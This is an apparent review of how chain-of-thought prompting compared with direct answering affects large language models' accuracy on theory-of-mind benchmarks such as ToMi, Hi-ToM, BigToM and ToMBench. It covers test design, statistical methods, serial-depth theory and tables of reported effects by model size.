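# Chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering on theory-of-mind tasks, and how the effect varies with model size

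## Belief questions, direct answers and written reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists soon built tests of it for children. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) places the decisive change at around age four, when children come to understand that someone can hold a false belief.

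Researchers now give the same kind of test to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece (a token) at a time. The model reads a short story and answers a question about what a character believes. Under direct answering, it answers without writing any reasoning first. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt makes it write intermediate steps before the answer. These steps help a great deal on arithmetic word problems, though the 2022 paper that made the method popular found this benefit only in large models. On belief questions, written steps raise the scores of some models and lower those of others. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), counted in billions (B).

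### One story and its questions

Many belief tests for language models descend from a story that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. In outline it runs:

> Sally and Anne are in a room with a basket and a box. Sally puts a marble in the basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back.

| Question | Kind | Answer |
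|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble now? | Reality question | Box |
| Where was the marble at the beginning? | Memory question | Basket |
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | False-belief question, first order | Basket |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is? | Second-order question | Basket |
| Where does Sally think the marble is, if she stayed in the room and watched Anne move it? | True-belief control | Box |

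The false-belief question is the main test because Sally's belief differs from the facts, so a model cannot answer correctly by reporting where the marble is. The other questions help detect models that pass without tracking beliefs. A model that always names the marble's current place gets the reality question and the true-belief control right but the false-belief question wrong. One that always names the first place would score 100% on a test made only of false-belief questions, without tracking what Sally believes. If a model misses the reality question, it has probably lost track of the story, and its answers about belief mean little.

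*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the order of a belief question as the number of mental-state attributions that the answer requires. The second-order question in the table has the same answer as the first-order question, so a model that ignores Anne and considers only what Sally thinks still gets it right. The answers would differ if Sally watched through the keyhole without Anne noticing. Sally would then think the marble is in the box, while Anne would think that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

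### The test sets

A single famous story is a poor test because it is very likely in the model's training data. Researchers therefore use sets of hundreds or thousands of questions, and seven of these sets recur in the literature on written reasoning.

ToMi, which Le, Boureau and Nickel published in 2019, stays closest to the Sally-Anne test. A program fills templates with names, rooms and containers, adds distracting sentences, and produces reality, memory, first-order and second-order questions for every story. Chen and colleagues note that Le, Boureau and Nickel also introduced a stricter score, which counts a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

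*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the template method to fourth-order questions ("Where does A4 think A3 thinks A2 thinks A1 thinks O is?"). Each story has five characters and one to three rounds of moving objects, and in half of the stories characters also make deceptive claims, publicly or in private. The correct answers usually differ across orders. This is a sensible precaution, because GPT-4's first- and second-order answers matched 72.4% of the time, while the correct answers match only 30.9% of the time.

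*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark built by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story skeletons and then assembling 25 versions of each. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The true-belief and false-belief versions differ in a single sentence, in which Noor either sees the swap or does not. The questions concern what Noor believes or what she will do next, and in the hardest versions the model must infer her belief from what she did.

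*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 generated conversations instead of stories. People leave and rejoin these conversations, missing what is said while they are away. In one, Kailey goes for coffee, the others discuss the breed of Linda's dog, and Kailey returns. Each missed fact has six types of question, covering what the person who left believes and who in the group knows the answer.

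*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains 696 stories whose characters have preferences and personalities, with 23 questions about each story. Some questions are about where a character thinks an object is. Others require further steps, such as working out whether the object has become harder for the character to get to. Still others are about a character's attitude to what someone else did.

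*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 2,860 handwritten questions in Chinese and English that cover eight tasks from psychology and 31 abilities. Only 882 of the questions concern belief. The rest deal with topics such as emotions, hints and social blunders, so an average over the whole set is a weak guide to how well a model handles false belief.

For *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had two language models play characters in conversation, each writing a private thought before it spoke. These thoughts, which the other character never saw, became the correct answers to 5,400 questions on beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other moments.

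| Test set | Highest order | Answer format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Second | A place; two containers per story | 50% between the two containers |
| BigToM | First | Two options | 50% |
| Hi-ToM | Fourth | 15 options | 6.7% |
| FANToM | Second | Two options, free text, lists of names, yes or no | 50% on two-option belief questions |
| OpenToM | Second | Mostly two or three answer classes | Macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two classes, 0.33 with three |
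| ToMBench | Second | Two or four options | 50% or 25% |
| ToMATO | Second | Four options | 25% |

OpenToM is scored by macro-F1. For each answer class, F1 combines the share of the model's answers in that class that are correct with the share of the class's true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. Changes in a score should be read against the benchmark's chance level. A model that falls from 60% to 50% on BigToM is doing no better than guessing, while a model at 50% on Hi-ToM is still far above chance.

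### The same question put three ways

The table below shows the false-belief question about Sally under direct answering and the two common forms of chain-of-thought prompting. The outputs illustrate what a competent model would write.

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the story and question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Answer with one word." | "Basket." |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." | "Sally put the marble in the basket and went out. She did not see Anne move it. So she still thinks it is in the basket. Answer: basket." |
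| Few-shot chain of thought | A worked example placed first: "Tom puts a key in the drawer and leaves. Mia moves the key to a jar. Where does Tom think the key is? Tom saw the key go into the drawer. He did not see Mia move it. Answer: drawer." | "Sally saw the marble go into the basket. She did not see Anne move it. Answer: basket." |

A "zero-shot" prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. Kim and colleagues use the exact phrase in the table, which they take from a 2022 paper by Kojima and colleagues. A few-shot prompt adds a worked example, here one that notes what the character saw and then what the character missed, and the model copies its pattern. This gives the experimenter more control over the reasoning steps, but the model now has an example as well as a prompt to write out its reasoning. The fair baseline is direct answering with the same example, minus its steps,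 because examples can raise scores even without reasoning. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that answered questions about the same story, with no reasoning in them, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on OpenToM from 42.5% to 56.4%.

Written steps can also lead a model to the wrong answer. It might write "The marble is in the box. Sally wants her marble, so she will look in the box", basing its answer on where the marble is rather than where Sally believes it is.

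The steps can influence the answer only if they come before it, because a language model produces text from left to right and can't change what it has already written. Prompts labelled "chain of thought" don't always require this order. The sample prompt that He and colleagues print for Hi-ToM includes instructions to think step by step but also to "Provide the answer first, and then explain it", so a model that follows it answers directly and then adds a justification.

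The way researchers collect answers can cause a similar problem. For ToMBench, Chen and colleagues have the model pick an option, and for most models they shuffle the options five times and keep the most frequent choice. Saxena and colleagues instead add each option to the end of the prompt, compute its probability under the model, and take the most probable one. Their chain-of-thought condition adds an instruction to think step by step before this scoring. As they describe the procedure, the model never writes the steps. Such a condition measures the effect of the instruction's wording rather than the effect of written reasoning.

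### Reasoning models and thinking mode

Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out its reasoning, usually in a few sentences at most. A reasoning model has had extra training to do this without being asked. Its developers typically use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes a long reasoning trace, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of trace that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model may write thousands of tokens by default, trying one approach, checking it and starting again.

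Some of these models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off. In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, turning it off places an empty reasoning block before the answer, and the model continues from there. Comparing the two settings keeps the parameters fixed, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary model may differ in size, training text and much else.

The "thinking off" setting is not quite the same as the older direct-answer condition. Reinforcement learning changed the parameters that the model uses whether thinking is on or off, so turning off the trace does not restore the model from before that training. The model can also still write reasoning steps in its visible answer unless the prompt forbids them. If it writes them, the experiment compares a long chain of thought with a short one.

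Long reasoning traces can also distort scores, because evaluators normally cap the number of tokens a model may produce. If a trace reaches the cap before the answer appears (truncation), evaluators usually mark the question wrong. Thinking mode can then seem to reduce accuracy when the model only reached the token limit, so a careful evaluation reports how often truncation occurred.

### Measuring the effect

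The chain-of-thought effect is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy with direct answering on the same questions, in percentage points. A model that scores 77% with written reasoning and 70% with direct answering has an effect of +7.

Because both conditions use the same questions, every question falls into one of four groups. Let a be the number that the model gets right both ways, b the number it gets right only with written reasoning, c the number it gets right only when answering directly, and d the number it gets wrong both ways. With n questions in all, the effect as a fraction is

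(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n.

The a questions cancel and the d questions never enter the numerator. Only the questions on which the two conditions disagree carry information about which is better. If written reasoning made no difference overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of b + c tosses, half should favour written reasoning, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Measuring the distance of b from that half in standard deviations gives

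z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

which statisticians know as McNemar's test. A z beyond about 2 in either direction would turn up by luck roughly one time in twenty.

Two invented models show what the pairing adds. Each answers 200 questions and scores 77% with written reasoning and 70% without.

| | a | b | c | d | Effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 130 | 24 | 10 | 36 | +7 | 2.40 |
| Model 2 | 100 | 54 | 40 | 6 | +7 | 1.44 |

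Model 1's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. For Model 2, written reasoning corrected 54 answers and made 40 wrong, and a net gain of 14 out of 94 changed answers could easily be chance. Readers can't see this difference between the models if a paper reports only the accuracies with and without written reasoning. They have to treat the two runs as separate samples, which gives a z of about 1.6 for both models.

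The formula overstates significance when there are few disagreements. A split of 6 to 1 gives a z of 1.89, close to the usual threshold, but by the exact coin-toss calculation, a split at least that uneven has a 12.5% probability. The test also assumes that questions are independent, and in most of these sets they are not. OpenToM has 23 questions per story and Hi-ToM has five, so a model that misreads one story may miss several questions. Resampling whole stories instead of single questions gives a more realistic margin of error. The formula does not apply to OpenToM's macro-F1, because that score is not a simple count of correct answers.

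Written reasoning can change many answers and still have a net effect of zero. Suppose it corrects 20 false-belief answers and turns 20 correct answers on the true-belief controls into wrong ones. Then b equals c and z is zero, although the model has changed 40 answers and may only have replaced one fixed way of answering with another. Counting b and c separately for false-belief and true-belief questions reveals this pattern.

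## Theory: when written steps should help a model track beliefs

The main theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to help is that a language model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but when each operation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. This limit is the model's serial depth. A longer story adds tokens but no layers, so it doesn't raise the limit. Writing a step down gets around the limit because the new token passes through the layers from the start, and the next pass can build on it.

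Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They treat the transformer as a circuit of logic gates. A model with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit can, however long the input. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on several serial tasks, including composing permutations of five items, which amounts to following five cups through a series of shuffles. The models needed many layers or failed altogether without written steps, but needed only a few layers with them.

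The benefit of written steps also depends on how many the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one item at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Someone who tracks who believes what in a Sally-Anne story works the same way, updating a record after each event. The theory therefore supports writing roughly one step per event, which is more than the two or three sentences that "Let's think step by step" often produces.

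Both results are about what some setting of the parameters could compute. They don't show that training finds that setting.

### One story, event by event

The story below follows the pattern of Hi-ToM, with four characters instead of five. All four start in the kitchen, where everyone present sees every move. At the end, Dan lies to Ava in private. Under Hi-ToM's rules, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, so Ava believes Dan.

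| Event | Pear | Ava thinks | Ben thinks | Cleo thinks | Dan thinks | Ben thinks Ava thinks | Dan thinks Ava thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the pear is in the box | Box | Box | Box | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| 1. Ava moves it to the crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| 2. Ava leaves | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| 3. Ben moves it to the basket | Basket | Crate | Basket | Basket | Basket | Crate | Crate |
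| 4. Ben leaves | Basket | Crate | Basket | Basket | Basket | Crate | Crate |
| 5. Cleo moves it to the drawer | Drawer | Crate | Basket | Drawer | Drawer | Crate | Crate |
| 6. Cleo leaves | Drawer | Crate | Basket | Drawer | Drawer | Crate | Crate |
| 7. Dan moves it to the jar | Jar | Crate | Basket | Drawer | Jar | Crate | Crate |
| 8. Dan leaves | Jar | Crate | Basket | Drawer | Jar | Crate | Crate |
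| 9. Dan tells Ava it is in the basket | Jar | Basket | Basket | Drawer | Jar | Crate | Basket |

The exits don't change anyone's beliefs when they happen, but they determine whose beliefs the later moves can change. A reader who misses event 2 will get Ava's belief wrong from event 3 onwards.

A full record also needs more columns as the order rises. If no chain names the same person twice, four characters have 4 first-order beliefs, 12 second-order, 24 third-order and 24 fourth-order. A move updates a nested belief only if everyone it names is in the room:

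| Move | People in the room | First-order updates | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the crate | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| To the basket | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| To the drawer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| To the jar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |

Answering a single question takes much less work. To find where Cleo thinks Ben thinks Ava thinks the pear is, a reader can check which of the four moves all three people were present for, then take the pear's location after the last such move. With m moves and a question of order k, this takes at most m × k checks, here 12. Hi-ToM stories average 26 lines and ToMi stories about 9, according to He and colleagues, so even first-order questions require quite different amounts of work in the two sets.

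Until Dan's lie, every nested belief in this story is the pear's place when the first of the named people left. A model could therefore also answer by finding that exit and then the last move before it, without keeping a running record. This works because each move overwrites the pear's previous place, whereas in the cup game the result of each shuffle depends on all the earlier ones. A circuit of fixed depth can look up the exit and the move in a story of any length, so the proofs about serial depth do not show that direct answering must fail here.

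Because of Dan's lie, the shortcut gives "crate" instead of "basket" for what Dan thinks Ava thinks. One more special rule would fix this case, but a model that relies on shortcuts needs a rule for every such complication, while one that writes down the updates needs only to apply the same few rules at each event.

Real models also probably have enough depth, in principle, to process nine events. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions, that Google's Gemma 3 models can do between one token and the next. The bound is 4,490 for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, so it is about 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times the parameters. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial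 Depth*, use a related measure and find that it closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. These are upper bounds, and a trained model may use little of the depth it has. If larger models do better on belief questions, better learned rules for updating and looking up beliefs are a likelier reason than greater depth.

### When errors accumulate

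Each written step can be wrong, which the serial-depth argument leaves out. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ToMi. Isabella moves some pajamas from a bottle to a drawer, and Benjamin then leaves the workshop. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, wrote that Benjamin had left before the move. The rest of its reasoning followed correctly from that mistake, so it answered with the bottle instead of the drawer.

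Suppose an answer needs k written updates, each is right with probability p, and one wrong update makes the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, accuracy with written reasoning is about p^k. Written reasoning then improves accuracy only if p^k is greater than d, the accuracy of direct answering, which means p must be greater than d^(1/k).

For k = 10:

| Invented model | p | Accuracy with reasoning, p^10 | Direct accuracy, d | Effect in points | p needed to break even |
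|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −7 | 0.942 |
| Middling | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 | +25 | 0.958 |
| Strong | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | +2 | 0.997 |

The weak model gets 93% of its steps right, but writing them still lowers its accuracy. Writing steps helps the middling model a lot and the strong model very little, because the strong model could gain at most three points. If p and d both rise with model size, the chain-of-thought effect can go from negative to strongly positive and then back towards zero.

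The effect of written steps also depends on the length of the story. If the weak model's direct accuracy stayed at 0.55, written steps would help it on any story needing eight updates or fewer. If the middling model's direct accuracy stayed at 0.65, written steps would start to hurt it at 43 updates. In practice, direct accuracy would probably fall on longer stories too, so experiments are needed to find the length at which written steps stop helping.

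The formula leaves out at least three things, and each can change the result.

Lucky guesses are the easiest factor to add. If a chain containing an error still reaches the right option with probability g, accuracy becomes p^k + (1 − p^k)g. For the weak model, this gives 0.52 with the 15 answer options of Hi-ToM, still a small loss. With two options it gives 0.74, which would be a gain of 19 points over the same direct accuracy. A model with the same error rate per step can therefore appear to gain or lose from reasoning depending on the number of answer options.

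A model may also correct its mistakes. If the weak model corrected half of its wrong updates, its effective p would rise to 0.965 and its accuracy to 0.70. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides some evidence against relying on this. It tracks how promising a response is after each step, and finds that thinking raises the share of responses that are promising throughout from 24% to 61%, while using a larger model raises it from 25% to 39%. Responses that start badly and recover explain little of the gain from either thinking or model size.

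Errors are also not independent. A model that is wrong about what Ava could see will probably repeat the mistake at every event. In the extreme case, where the ten updates are either all right or all wrong, the weak model's accuracy is 0.93 instead of 0.48. The formula p^k therefore underestimates accuracy when errors cluster.

The general idea has support outside belief tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer, and the best length is shorter for more capable models. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes error to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens.

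He et al. suggest that the same kind of error cascade explains why step-by-step prompts helped so little on Hi-ToM, especially in stories with lies. A false claim misleads the model at one step, and later steps build on that mistake. This explanation is plausible in general, but it fits their own experiment badly because their sample prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning.

### Evidence from mathematics, code and general knowledge

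Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested the serial-depth argument on ordinary benchmarks. The study used three models without built-in reasoning traces and took 800 questions from each benchmark, or all 164 in the case of HumanEval. For direct answering, a cap of 32 tokens on most benchmarks left no room to work anything out in writing. With chain-of-thought prompting the cap was 2,048 tokens. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in advance, after seeing a few early results. The effects, in percentage points, were:

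| Benchmark | Content | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The most useful result for belief tasks comes from comparing shorter and longer problems within one benchmark, GSM8K. On problems that take two or three calculations, Qwen-32B scored 53.8% directly and 94.8% with written steps. On those that take four to six, it scored 18.0% directly and 91.5% with written steps. If problems in the second group typically took five calculations, 91.5% corresponds to a p of about 0.98. So for this model and this kind of step, errors accumulate slowly and written steps raise accuracy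 substantially.

The HumanEval results are weak evidence for the pattern in the invented example, though they resemble it, with a loss for the smallest model and a gain for the largest. Direct answers could run to 256 tokens on this benchmark, since a function doesn't fit in 32, so the comparison is between writing code at once and explaining it first. The direct scores are also odd, because the 7B model got 74.4% and the 32B model only 62.2%. Kurtulush calls the 7B model's loss "unexplained".

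An earlier draft of the study also reported large losses on MMLU and ARC. The losses came from a scoring program that took the first standalone capital letter in the output as the answer. When a model went through the options in order, the program recorded "A" regardless of the model's final answer. Many belief benchmarks are multiple choice, so the same scoring error could affect their results.

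Kurtulush tested no belief tasks. A formal bound motivated the study, but Kurtulush uses it only as motivation because it doesn't rule out direct solutions at real prompt lengths. For Qwen-7B, it would do so only for a prompt of about 10^(10^34) tokens. The results also can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from the benefit of more computation of any kind.

Belief tracking can resemble either GSM8K or MMLU, depending on the question. The original Sally-Anne question requires tracking one exit and one move, and a model can look up the answer in the story, as it might recall a fact for MMLU. A third-order question about a long Hi-ToM story is closer to a GSM8K word problem with many calculations, at least for a model that hasn't learned the shortcut.

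Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, draw a similar distinction using far more data. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

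Sprague and colleagues call a task symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system behind it. They include entity tracking, which means following the state of things through a series of changes. ToMi and Hi-ToM fit this definition well, since a short program can produce the stories and work out the correct answers. But Sprague and colleagues found little or no gain on SocialIQa, which asks about everyday social situations. Much of ToMBench, with its questions about hints and social blunders, looks more like SocialIQa. MuSR, whose long stories mix formal rules with common sense, fell in between, with significant gains in 6 of the 14 models. An average over "theory-of-mind tasks" could therefore combine questions where written steps should help a good deal with questions where they should hardly matter.

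Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, which is turning a problem into a formal description, from execution, which is carrying out the plan. On mathematics and logic, written steps helped mainly with execution. In a belief story, planning means working out who saw what, and execution means applying the updates in order. GPT-4's mistake about Benjamin was in planning. If most errors on belief questions are like that one, the gains on mathematics are a poor predictor of how written steps will affect answers to belief questions.

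### How much there is to track

Huang and colleagues offer a way to measure how difficult a belief problem is. They count the changes to the object or belief that the question is about, and add the changes to everything else at a discount:

complexity = T(asked about) + τ × the sum of T(everything else),

where T is the number of changes and τ is between 0.05 and 0.2. In the kitchen story, what Dan thinks Ava thinks changes only at events 1 and 9, so that question has a low first term despite the length of the story. Huang and colleagues labelled 50 problems from each of five test sets by hand. The table gives their average counts, the complexity these imply at τ = 0.1, and the best accuracy they list with chain-of-thought prompting.

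| Test set | Relevant changes | Other changes | Complexity | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.1 | 73.6% |
| MindGames (logic puzzles about knowledge) | 1.22 | 5.24 | 1.7 | 55.2% |
| ToMi | 2.62 | 4.27 | 3.0 | 62.9% |
| Adv-CSFB (altered false-belief stories) | 3.24 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 70.9% |
| FANToM | 2.44 | 59.42 | 8.4 | 40.3% |

Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between complexity and the average error rate of four models. The best scores follow complexity less closely. For example, models do much better on Adv-CSFB than on MindGames, even though Adv-CSFB has more to track. There are only five test sets, and FANToM alone accounts for a good part of the pattern.

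Most of these problems involve one to five changes, so k = 10 is already high for the usual benchmarks, and at k = 3 even the weak model's p of 0.93 gives an accuracy of 0.80. Accumulated errors can hardly explain a large loss on ToMi unless single steps are much less reliable than that. FANToM is hard mainly because the model must pick out two or three relevant changes from about sixty others. Written reasoning might help with that, or it might bring irrelevant details into the answer. Huang and colleagues did not test their measure on higher orders of belief, and it predicts how hard a problem is, not how much written reasoning helps.

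### Tasks where reasoning does harm

Reasoning can also lower accuracy in ways other than accumulated errors. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They expected reasoning to make models do worse too, if the reason people do worse also applies to models.

Chain-of-thought prompting hurt performance on three of the tasks. In the first, models saw 15 strings of letters from an artificial grammar and then judged whether new strings belonged to it. People pick up such patterns without being able to state them. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when answering directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought prompting. On a smaller sample, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The second task was recognising faces, where all six models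 that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with written reasoning. In the third, models learned labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it with certainty. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list when answering directly and 12.5 with reasoning, probably because it kept returning to the feature that worked 80% of the time.

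Reasoning did no consistent harm in the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its effects as mixed in the published version. When the task was to spot a logical inconsistency, GPT-4o was close to chance when answering directly, and reasoning raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can do much harm only where direct answering already works reasonably well.

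Belief tracking has little in common with the grammar and face tasks, because the events of a belief story are already in words and the rule for updating beliefs is easy to state. It is closer to the vehicle task, where the rule also has exceptions. "People believe what they last saw" works for most false-belief stories but fails when someone hears about the move or watches through a keyhole. A model that writes the rule down may then apply it to a story where it doesn't hold, which would lower accuracy most on altered stories and true-belief controls.

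In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker intends when the literal reading is wrong. It hurt in some other categories, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further thinking led it to abandon that answer. Contrary to what the SocialIQa result would suggest, reasoning might therefore help on questions about hints, even though they don't need a long series of updates.

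The grammar task also differs in how the loss varies with model size. Under the step-error account, a larger model should lose less because its steps are more reliable. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.0 points and the 70B model lost 8.8, though the smaller model was already near chance and its score could not fall much further.

### What later evidence can test

These accounts lead to different expectations for belief questions:

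| Observation | If serial depth is the limit | If step errors accumulate | If reasoning displaces a good first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More events or higher order | The gain grows | The gain shrinks, or becomes a loss, once p^k falls faster than d | Length matters less than exceptions to the usual rule |
| Larger models | The gain persists on long stories, because depth grows slowly | A loss becomes a gain, then fades near the ceiling | Losses are largest where direct accuracy is high |
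| Text behind new errors | Missing or skipped updates | A false update, followed by sound steps | A general rule applied to an exception, or true updates and a wrong conclusion |
| A prompt that spells out each update | Helps if it covers every event | Helps most where p is low | Can do further harm if the rule doesn't fit the story |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. Written steps might help it on a third-order question but hurt it on a true-belief control. The most informative experiments therefore report the effect separately by belief order, story length and whether the belief is true or false.

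Some results would count against the whole framework. On a story with a single move, accumulated errors could not explain a large loss unless the model is very unreliable even on one update, and serial depth would be a poor explanation for a large gain. If longer reasoning lowers accuracy on stories of the same length, as *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) suggests for some reasoning models, then the number of updates a story requires is a poor measure of k. The number of steps the model actually writes, including those it didn't need, would matter instead.

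## Experiments that change only the prompt

The simplest way to measure the effect of written reasoning is to ask a model the same questions twice and change only the prompt. Several teams did this with belief questions in 2023 and early 2024. They tested models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The comparisons are still useful because the published tables are detailed enough to trace some of the gains and losses to their causes.

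*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) reports the earliest of these tests. It uses 16 short stories adapted from brain-imaging research. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under the bed. The model must say whether Sarah assumes her shoes are under her dress. Each model answered every question 20 times in free text, and the two researchers marked the answers by hand. The other tests in the table use familiar benchmarks.

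| Test | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 stories | "Read the scenario and answer the following question" | Adds "Let's think step by step" | 16, each asked 20 times | 4 |
| BigToM | "Keep your answer concise, few words are enough" | "Reason step by step before answering" | 200 stories, six main versions of each | 6 |
| Hi-ToM | Pick an option without explaining | Explain step by step as well | 600 | 4 |
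| FANToM | The question alone | Adds "let's think step by step" | 1,415 belief questions, plus other types | 6 in the comparison by order |
| ToMBench | "Please only output the most likely answer index" | "Please first think step by step" | 2,860 in each of two languages | 10 |

None of these prompts contains a worked example, but they differ in how well they isolate the effect of written reasoning. ToMBench isolates it best, because its direct prompt allows only the answer and its reasoning prompt requires steps first. The direct prompt for the 16 stories allows a model to explain its answer, so some of the "direct" answers may already contain reasoning. On BigToM, the reasoning prompt for chat models also tells them to always pick an option, while the direct prompt does not. As described earlier, the sample reasoning prompt for Hi-ToM asks for the answer before the explanation.

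### Results with a bare instruction

The next table gives the chain-of-thought effect in percentage points, with the accuracies under direct answering and written reasoning in brackets. The BigToM figures average three kinds of question, in the versions that don't state the character's initial belief. A BigToM story counts as correct only if the model gets both its true-belief and false-belief versions right, so guessing would give 25%. 0613 and 1106 are versions that OpenAI released in June and November 2023.

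| Model | 16 stories | BigToM | Hi-ToM | FANToM, first-order belief | ToMBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10 (79 → 89) | +2.3 (72.0 → 74.3) | +1.8 (58.1 → 59.9) | June: +2.1 (63.8 → 65.9); October: −3.3 (49.1 → 45.8) | 0613: +4.0 (67.3 → 71.3); 1106: −1.2 (74.8 → 73.6) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +6 (50 → 56) | −7.0 (29.3 → 22.3) | +8.0 (27.5 → 35.5) | +26.6 (21.2 → 47.8) | 0613: +1.3 (57.4 → 58.7); 1106: +1.4 (58.7 → 60.1) |
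| davinci-003 | Gain, from 63 | +2.0 (38.0 → 40.0) | – | +8.5 (15.4 → 23.9) | – |
| davinci-002 | No gain, from 68 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 2 | – | +13.3 (47.0 → 60.3) | – | – | – |
| Claude v1.3 | – | +6.3 (47.0 → 53.3) | – | – | – |
| Claude Instant | – | – | +0.7 (45.7 → 46.3) | – | – |
| LLaMA 65B | – | −23.7 (45.3 → 21.7) | – | – | – |
| Guanaco 65B | – | – | −2.3 (33.3 → 31.0) | – | – |
| Llama 2 Chat | – | – | – | 70B: +14.5 (15.0 → 29.5) | 13B: +2.0 (45.7 → 47.7) |
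| Falcon 40B | – | – | – | +28.6 (39.3 → 67.9) | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | – | – | – | – | −4.8 (50.8 → 46.0) |
| Qwen 14B | – | – | – | – | −1.9 (54.8 → 52.9) |
| Baichuan2 13B | – | – | – | – | −4.2 (45.4 → 41.2) |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | – | +5.0 (22.0 → 27.0) | +0.6 (51.3 → 51.9) |
| ChatGLM3 6B | – | – | – | – | +5.7 (37.3 → 43.0) |

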